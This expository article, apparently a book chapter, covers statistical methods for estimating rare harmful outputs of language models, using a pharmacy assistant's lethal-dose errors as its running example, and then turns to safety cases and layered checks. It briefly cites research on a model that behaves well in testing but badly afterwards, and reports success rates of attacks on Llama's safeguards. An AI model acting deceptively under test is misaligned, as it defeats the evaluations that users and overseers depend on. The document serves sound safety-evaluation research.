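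| Activation extrapolation | Fits a distribution to the model's internal values | The model's internals | Inputs |
| Exact lower bounds | Adds up the probabilities of the violations found | The model's probability for each next word, and usually its internals | Outputs |

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the team divides inputs into groups before the test, samples each group separately and combines the results according to each group's share of traffic. Suppose pharmacists can recognise a risky 2% of questions, such as those about syrups sold in several strengths. The assistant gives an excessive dose in 4% of answers to these questions and in 0.02% of answers to all others. Its overall violation rate is

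0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.0002 = 0.000996

or almost exactly 0.1%.

The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance. A group with share *W*, violation rate *v* and *n* test cases adds *W*²*v*(1 − *v*)/*n* to the estimate's variance, and the standard error is the square root of the total variance. The team could divide 3,000 questions in several ways.

| Choice of 3,000 questions | Risky questions | Other questions | Standard error (percentage points) |
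|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 60 | about 2,940 | 0.058 |
| Even split | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.037 |
| Best split | 660 | 2,340 | 0.032 |

The best split makes each group's sample proportional to *W*√(*v*(1 − *v*)), which is 0.0039 for the risky questions and 0.0139 for the others. A random sample would need about 9,400 questions to be as precise.

A threefold saving is modest, given that the pharmacists already know where 80% of the violations occur. The remaining 20% are spread over 98% of the traffic, at a rate of 1 in 5,000, and the team has no better way to find them than random sampling. Even with the best split, the questions in that 98% account for more than three-quarters of the variance.

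Stratification helps even less with an acceptance test. About 63% of the time, the 2,340 other questions would produce no violation. The upper confidence bound on their violation rate would then be about 0.13%, which is too high to meet the overall tolerance of 0.1% even if the risky questions never produced a violation.

The team can reduce the sample much further if it can rule out violations in most of its traffic without testing. Suppose only 1% of questions concern medicines for which a plausible mistake could kill someone. An overall tolerance of 1 in 1 million then allows 1 lethal dose in 10,000 answers to those questions. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,050 clean answers instead of 4.6 million. But this hundredfold reduction depends on the pharmacists' list of such medicines being complete. If they leave out a stomach remedy that can kill people with kidney disease, the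 test will never include a question about it.

Testing risky questions more often also leaves fewer cases for finding surprises elsewhere. Suppose a kind of question outside the risky group makes up 1 in 10,000 of all traffic. A random sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one question of that kind. The chance falls to 21% with the best split and 14% with the even split.

### Importance sampling

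Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual answers. For a single question, write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the assistant gives answer *y*, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if that answer violates the critical condition and 0 if it does not. The probability of a violation is the sum over all possible answers:

*v* = Σ *p*(*y*)*h*(*y*)

Now take a second source of answers, called the *proposal*, that gives answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*) and produces violations more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) leaves the sum unchanged:

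*v* = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

This is the average of [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]*h*(*y*) over answers drawn from the proposal. The team can therefore estimate it by drawing *n* answers from the proposal, adding up the weights *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) of the violations, and dividing by *n*. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every violation that the assistant can.

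Suppose the assistant overstates the dose of a painkiller in 1 of 50,000 answers and the proposal does so in 1 of 5. If every such answer is 10,000 times as likely under the proposal, each violation has a weight of 1/10,000. About 100 of 500 answers from the proposal would be violations, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/10,000)/500, or 1 in 50,000. Its standard error would be about 9% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 million answers for the same precision.

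The method works much less well when the proposal makes some kinds of violation more frequent but not others. Suppose the assistant doubles the number of tablets in 1 of 100,000 answers and halves the time between doses in another 1 of 100,000. The proposal makes the first error in 1 of 5 answers but the second in only 1 of 1 million, so the first has a weight of 1/20,000 and the second a weight of 10. In 99.95% of tests with 500 answers, the second error never appears and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.05%, a single answer with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 2%, a thousand times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the average over all possible tests correct.

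Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these effects. If *r* is the share of the proposal's answers that are violations, then

(standard error / *v*)² = [(1 − *r*) + *D*] / (*nr*)

where *D* measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different violations. When it amplifies them all equally, *D* is zero and only the number of violations matters. In the example with two errors, *D* is about 50,000 and the standard error is 22 times the true rate. The team would not notice, because nearly every test would contain only violations with equal weights, which would suggest an error of about 9%. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal has neglected other ways to fail.

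Long answers make the weights harder to control. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word, so the weight is also a product. If the proposal makes each word of a 100-word answer 5% less likely, the weight is 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 169.

### Results with altered models

Generating 10,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests had revealed many more failures than generating one, but it takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues therefore applied importance sampling to the same requests, with an altered version of each model as the proposal. The altered version gave harmful answers more readily. A stronger alteration produces more violations but also makes the proposal less like the original model, so they searched for a setting that kept the estimates stable.

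The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of containing a violation.

However, the comparison leaves out every request for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no violation, which is 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These include the rarest failures, for which the method would be most useful. The reference figures are also imprecise at low rates. One violation in 10,000 answers is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

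Some of the estimates are far too low for ordinary sampling to check. Angell and colleagues estimated a 5-in-a-trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one offensive request. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but it rose to 14% for one of 25 rewordings. A zero means only that the altered model's answers contained no violation, and does not show how the model responds to other wordings.

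The pharmacy's customers mostly ask innocent questions, so a second experiment is more relevant to them. Angell and colleagues measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions, with 20 questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer fault. The researchers had to choose questions that provoked these faults fairly often so that they could check the estimates.

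Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular words or word fragments. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), and trained an altered copy of the model for each event. For word-presence events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. When each estimate used 128 answers from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 10,000, but not to tell whether a rate of 0.5 in 1 million is below a tolerance of 1 in 1 million.

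Angell and colleagues' method builds the altered model from examples of the failure, which may be hard to get when failures are rare. Yang and colleagues instead train on a substitute signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If the signal is low for some kinds of failure, the altered model will rarely produce them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so the pharmacy cannot use either if it rents its model from another company and can only send it questions. Both also address rare answers to a given question, so they don't find rare questions. Suppose the team draws 10,000 questions at random and learns the exact chance of a lethal answer to each. A kind of question that makes up 1 in 1 million of the traffic and always receives a lethal answer would use up the whole tolerance by itself, but the sample has a 99% chance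 of missing it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst question will be among many more questions than the test contains. For each test question, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than checking a single answer, because a question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer and one with a 1 in a billion chance would probably both pass, even though the first is much riskier.

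They convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The expected score for the worst of *n* questions is the score that 1/*n* of questions exceed.

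In practice, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the pharmacy's questions have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a lethal answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1.7% chance of a lethal answer, compared with about 0.01% for the worst question in a test of 1,000.

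Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

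The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. If a team treated the forecast as an upper limit, the true rate would exceed it about one time in three, sometimes by a lot.

Most of these experiments measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate in a single step, so they ignored other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would produce the keyword in more than half its answers. Angell and colleagues see their estimates as a way to avoid both the narrow target and the computation that repeated sampling requires. They estimated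 the risk of 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results.

The pharmacy's tolerance applies to all answers together, not to the worst question. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* questions with one answer each:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

With 1,000 test requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. This chance could be high even when no single request was very risky.

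Extending the line assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as later ones and that the worst questions follow the same pattern as the ten riskiest in the test. If a manufacturer has changed the strength of one obscure medicine, the assistant may always give a lethal dose for it. If questions about that medicine make up 1 in 100,000 of the traffic, the line would put their risk at about 1.7% when it is really 100%, and the ten highest scores would not show the error.

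### Subset simulation

Every potentially lethal dose is also above the labelled maximum, so

P(lethal) = P(above the maximum) × P(lethal, given above the maximum)

If both probabilities on the right are 1 in 1,000, the one on the left is 1 in 1 million. *Subset simulation*, which engineers developed for the safety of structures, splits a small probability into larger ones in this way. Each factor takes far fewer cases to estimate than the product. The difficulty is that the second factor requires thousands of excessive doses, and ordinary sampling produces only one per 1,000 answers. The method therefore generates new cases from the ones it has:

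1. Draw 20,000 cases from real use and score each by how close it comes to failure.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them is the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these cases to produce 20,000 new ones, rejecting changes that fall below the threshold and accepting the others at rates that preserve the frequencies of real use.
4. Raise the threshold in the same way until it reaches failure.
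5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of the final set that fails.

Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about five levels, or 100,000 cases. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 10 million cases that ordinary sampling needs for a standard error of 10% of the true rate.

Subset simulation can address rare inputs, rare outputs or both, depending on what the team changes in step 3. But it needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. The stated dose divided by the lethal dose might work as the score when errors grow with the complexity of the question. It would not work if the assistant confuses two medicines with similar names, gives a lethal dose for one and answers every similar question correctly. If such questions make up 1 in 1 million of the traffic, the first 20,000 cases have a 2% chance of including one. If they include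 none, small changes to other high-scoring cases are unlikely to produce one, so the estimate would probably miss this failure entirely. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a competing method that makes small changes to answers. The method found no failures for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

For many products, nobody knows how to write a suitable score, so Wang and colleagues learn one from examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. In a test with slightly altered images of handwritten digits, a classifier's average failure rate was 0.403%, which ordinary sampling could measure because such failures are not very rare. The learned scores gave estimates of 0.402% to 0.403% but required about 50% more queries than an ordinary version of subset simulation, which gave 0.96%.

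The second test concerned attempts to get round the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases. Wang and colleagues calculated much lower violation rates by assuming that only a small share of users, such as 1 in 1,000, would attempt an attack, and multiplying the success rate by that share. They corrected the estimates with a factor measured on labelled examples from the target population. When they applied the factor from one type of attack to another, the error rose to about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured the factor again. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures for which a team has no labelled examples.

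In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that works on unfinished answers instead of making small changes to finished cases. They interrupt a model partway through its answers and devote more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. For example, if a program continues one unfinished answer in ten copies, each copy counts for a tenth of the original. All the answers come from the original model, so the team does not have to build an altered one. However, the team needs access to the model's internal values to judge the unfinished answers. If those values don't help predict a particular failure, the method devotes little of its budget to the answers that lead to it.

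*Bayesian safety validation* suits systems that engineers can test but not inspect, provided that a few numbers can describe each input. For a detector of runway signs, these might be the distance, the height of the sun and the thickness of the fog. Customers' questions are too varied to describe this way. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the most informative conditions to test next, and then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. It addresses rare inputs, but it can miss a narrow region of failures between tested conditions because the statistical model assumes that similar conditions give similar results.

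### The Alignment Research Center's work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies failures so severe that they should not happen even once. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Developers could define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every situation in real use at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

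In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such low rates on very small models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next word or word fragment, so only the inputs were random. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or computer code, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular word. They selected words with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

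Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the model choose the rare word and weighted each by its real probability. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero. The weights also require the exact probability of every input. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they drew each part of an input independently, but nobody knows the exact probability of a customer's question. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate the inputs, but the result would then apply to the questions that model writes.

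The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate the failure rate without finding an input that causes the failure. ARC's main version records the model's internal values for a sample of inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so *n* inputs provide *n*² artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would make the model choose the rare word.

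The pharmacy team would use similar reasoning if it estimated how often the syrup, a toddler and a double-strength bottle appear together in a question by multiplying the share of questions that mention each one. ARC's method has the same weakness as that estimate, because two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach extreme values together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the estimates.

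Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. A simpler form of extrapolation, based on a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number for every word. The measure of accuracy was

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. It penalises an estimate that is ten times too low by 6.7 points and one that is ten times too high by 1.4, which suits safety work. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other words. A team with a real product would not know any true probabilities, so its estimates could be worse.

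ARC still prefers extrapolation for the long term, because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Its example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number computed from a text. Finding a text that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers. It is uncertain whether this advantage carries over to real products. The experiments covered only single words from tiny models, and ARC acknowledges that the failures people worry about involve long answers or actions.

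### Estimates and guarantees

A release decision requires an upper limit on the true violation rate, but the guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove gives a lower limit. Under their assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate will ever be 20 or more times the true rate. An estimate of 30 in 1 million would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is above 1.5 in 1 million. But an estimate of 1 in 10 million, although below a tolerance of 1 in 1 million, would not rule out a true rate of 1 in 1,000.

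Importance sampling has a similar guarantee that at most 1 in 20 of its estimates will be 20 or more times the true rate. The estimates are never negative and are right on average, so if more than 1 in 20 were that high, their average would exceed the true rate. No similar argument limits how often the estimates are too low, and in the example with two kinds of error, 99.95% of them were.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the probability of harm without random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a program can calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The program explores possible answers to one fixed prompt, starting with those that seem most likely to be harmful. Whenever an unfinished answer is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total. The true probability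 of harm is at least this total, because any harmful answers the program has not found would add to it.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the program generated 1,000 words and word fragments and proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2%. This comparison makes sampling look worse than it is, because an upper limit of 5.2% corresponds to only about 70 answers, and a few thousand more would have lowered it considerably. But sampling would have needed millions of answers to show that the probability was above zero.

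Such a bound could prove that the pharmacy assistant is unsafe. Suppose the website has a button that sends a preset question about a painkiller, and a fifth of all questions come from it. If the program finds lethal answers to that question whose probabilities add up to 6 in 1 million, the overall rate is at least 1.2 in 1 million, which exceeds the tolerance. The proof still depends on the judge having correctly classified those answers as lethal.

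A low total would not prove that the assistant is safe, because the program may have missed harmful answers. To prove safety for this question, it would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%. This is infeasible for free text because the assistant can word its answers in too many ways. It is possible if the assistant must reply with a single number from a short list, because the program can then calculate the probability of every answer. But the program would have to repeat the calculation for each question, so rare questions would remain a problem.

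The team could also try to get an upper limit from importance sampling by drawing half of its answers from the original model and half from the altered one. No weight could then exceed 2, so a single answer could no longer distort the estimate. But if the altered model never produces some kind of lethal answer, only the original half can reveal it. To show with 95% confidence that such answers occur less than once in 1 million, the team would need about 6 million answers in total, twice as many as ordinary sampling would need.

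Rare-event estimates are more useful for rejecting an assistant than for approving one. If the team estimates a lethal-dose rate of 30 in 1 million, it can examine the answers that led to the estimate and start repairs without checking millions of others. If the estimate is 1 in 10 million, the failures the team looked for are probably rare enough, but it still has no upper limit on the rate of failures it didn't look for.

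## Tolerances too strict to demonstrate by testing

The pharmacy's tolerance for lethal doses is 1 in 1 million answers. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent questions with no failures, which is three months of the assistant's traffic. The judge also has to classify every answer correctly. Rare-event estimation needs fewer cases, but it gives no upper limit on the rate of failures that nobody looked for.

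A computer can produce 3 million answers fairly cheaply. Checking them at one a minute would take pharmacists 50,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 28 people. A large chain might be able to afford this once, but the result applies only to the version tested. If the team replaced its language model twice a year, it would have to repeat the test each time. A tolerance of 1 in 10 million would require 30 months of questions, and the customers' questions would probably have changed by then too.

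### Deaths per mile

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because the estimate would have to rest on about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before release. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

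Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, mostly while carrying passengers rather than in testing before release. That total, which runs through June 2026, is the sum of the figures Waymo publishes for its five areas. It was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet now covers more miles in three months than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would in two years.

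Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, a difference of 55, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. The upper confidence bound for three events is 7.75, and even that many crashes would be 87% fewer than 58. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

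The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

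The figures come from Waymo, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed. Analysts it cites note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The software has presumably changed many times over those miles, but the formula assumes a single version.

### What a clean record implies

The limit for civil aircraft is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this limit is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

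The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to this standard. If a program has a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

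Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. The pharmacy assistant receives only about 23 questions a minute, so testing it at that speed would save time. But the tester also has to check whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than producing it.

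Very strict tolerances remain impractical to demonstrate even when faults are repaired during the test. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command-and-control program, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

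Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a failure-free past implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for a time *T* without failing. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief about the rate then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*T*. Averaging the chance of survival over all those possible rates gives the probability that the system runs for a further time *t* without failing:

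*T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, this probability is one half. So after a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are even, and to have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a system must first run for a billion hours without failing.

The same formula applies to questions. After 3 million answers without a lethal dose, there is a 50% chance that the next 3 million will also contain none. The chance that the next ten years, or 120 million questions, will contain none is 3/123, or 2.4%. Even a very long clean record is therefore weak evidence that a much longer period will also be clean. This is consistent with the test result, because a product that meets the tolerance may still give up to 120 lethal doses in those ten years.

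An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they will test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe in those odds before the test begins.

### The gap for machine learning

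Machine learning is far from such targets, according to the National Academies. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, researchers consider an error rate of 5% excellent. Safety standards for critical software aim for failure rates below 1 in 1 billion, which is 50 million times lower. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

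The comparison is rough because one figure is in errors per photograph and aviation limits are in failures per hour. Many errors are also harmless, and a system can combine several images before it acts, as Pai's runway alert does. However, a camera that took ten pictures a second and misread 5% of them would make 1,800 errors an hour, so the problem remains when errors are counted per hour.

Better models will reduce the error rate, but they will not shorten the test, because its length depends on the tolerance. Mathematical proof cannot yet replace testing for the models themselves. The National Academies say that existing verification methods cannot feasibly be scaled to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A team that wants to claim such a low error rate therefore has to use other evidence as well or rely less on the model.

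### Prior evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines test results with earlier evidence without requiring a complete prior distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who can state only a claim about a system and their confidence in it. The analyst then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. This avoids the weakness in Winkler and colleagues' example, where the shape of the prior implied strong beliefs that nobody had stated.

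Suppose the pharmacy team has confidence *c* that the rate of lethal doses is at most *y*, or 1 in 10 million. The least favourable prior places this part of its belief at exactly 1 in 10 million. It places the rest just above the tolerance *t*, because an assistant there is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. After *n* clean answers, the odds that the rate exceeds the tolerance are

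[(1 − *c*)/*c*] × [(1 − *t*)/(1 − *y*)]ⁿ

For a 95% probability that the assistant meets the tolerance, these odds must be at most 1 to 19.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 75% | 2.1 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method does not reduce the testing needed, compared with the ordinary test, if the team starts out only 50% confident, and it requires no testing if the team is already 95% confident. It makes the role of prior belief explicit, but the team still has to justify that belief.

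The team could point to the record of its development method as justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of *k* earlier products, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But success here means a lethal-dose rate of at most 1 in 10 million, and showing that for one earlier product would take about 30 million answers without a lethal dose.

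The earlier products would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini say no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. They accept that evidence from several sources supports a stronger claim than any one source does, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement.

### A narrower use

A team can also reduce what the model has to do. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to achieve a certain safety performance. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, aim for models that work everywhere. Waymo's use of mapped urban roads is one such restriction.

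Suppose again that 1% of the pharmacy's questions are about medicines for which a plausible mistake could kill someone. The website could ask customers to choose their medicine from a menu and send questions about those medicines to a pharmacist. At three minutes each, the 10,000 questions a month would take 500 hours of pharmacists' time.

The team would then have to test the menu and the software behind it. It could assume pessimistically that every dangerous question that gets through receives a lethal answer. To meet the overall tolerance, the software could then let through at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous questions. The team could show this with 95% confidence by testing about 30,000 such questions, provided the software correctly sent all of them to a pharmacist. Checking whether a question concerns a listed medicine is much easier than checking a dose.

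The claim still depends on the list being complete. The test must also include customers who misuse the menu, for example by choosing a skin cream and then asking in the text box about a relative's morphine.

### A simple check on outputs

For the remaining medicines, or for all of them if the chain does not want to exclude any, the chain could put a small program between the model and the customer. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into simple, separate subsystems and making safety monitors as independent of the main system as possible.

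In the pharmacy's version, the model would fill in a form with the medicine, its type, the customer's age group, the dose and the time between doses. The program would compare these with a table of labelled maximums and block anything above them. It would write the final sentence itself, so no other figure could reach the customer. With 500 medicines, five types and six age groups, the table would have at most 15,000 entries. A pharmacist could check every entry against the labels in about 250 hours, and a mathematical proof could show that the program never passes a dose above the figure in the table.

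Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. The pharmacy's check is suited to formal verification because the proof covers a few lines of ordinary software, not the model.

Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description of the product rather than to the real product. The pharmacy's program could follow its specification perfectly and still pass a lethal dose if the table contained an error or the model entered a toddler as an adult. Customers could confirm the age and medicine before seeing the dose, which would catch some of these errors.

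British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, allowed for such doubts by setting a fixed limit. Engineers could not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. If the pharmacy applied the same limit to its program, the model could be allowed to propose a lethal dose in at most 1 answer in 100, and 299 answers without a lethal dose would be enough to show that it met this requirement. But multiplying the failure rates of the program and the model is valid only if the program is no more likely to fail when the model does.

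### Layers that fail together

As with one model that checks another's answers, two layers that each fail 1 time in 1,000 reach 1 in 1 million only if they fail independently. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the second layer misses 10% of what the first one lets through, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the tolerance, although each layer still appears to have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 when tested alone.

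Layers can fail together even when separate teams build them and neither copies the other's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one layer fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, each layer fails on 10% of them, and neither ever fails on an easy question. Each layer then fails on 1 in 1,000 questions overall. Even if their failures on hard questions are unrelated, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all questions, or 1 in 10,000.

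Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two such versions would fail together about once in 2 million inputs. Coincident failures were much more common than they would be if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

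Littlewood and Strigini conclude from experiments like this one that separately written versions are more reliable together than alone, but the gain is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. In the example with hard questions, the second layer reduces the failure rate tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

Critics could also object that these programs failed far more often than aircraft software is supposed to. Butler and Finelli agree that the results do not carry over directly, but they point out that the same limit applies to any experiment that seemed to support independence. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, coincident failures would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually occur once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years, probably see none, and wrongly conclude that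 the versions were independent.

The pharmacy team faces the same difficulty. It needs about 3,000 of the first layer's failures to show with 95% confidence that the second layer misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them. The first layer fails once per 1,000 questions, so collecting that many failures takes about 3 million questions, as many as testing the whole system directly. The team could create artificial failures instead, but the second layer might catch those more easily than real ones.

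A second layer that works differently from the model, such as the table of labelled maximums, is more likely to help. But this is an argument about how the system works, and the team has to judge how far to trust it.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The National Academies describe it as a way for many industries to present their safeguards and the evidence for them. National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that a claim has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The pharmacy's case might contain these parts:

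1. The claim is that at most 1 in 1 million questions submitted through the website's form receives a potentially lethal dose.
2. In a test of 3,000 representative questions, the model proposed no lethal dose, so its rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.
3. The program blocks every dose above the table's maximum, and a proof and tests of all 15,000 entries support this.
4. The table comes from the labels and not from a model, so the program should not share the model's errors about maximum doses.
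5. The argument assumes that the table is current and that the form contains the correct age and medicine.

The test supports a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the rest of the argument has to justify a further factor of 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption is false and, to be cautious, counting the system as failed in that case. A less cautious version would suit the pharmacy, because the model's own accuracy would still protect customers if the argument about the program were wrong.

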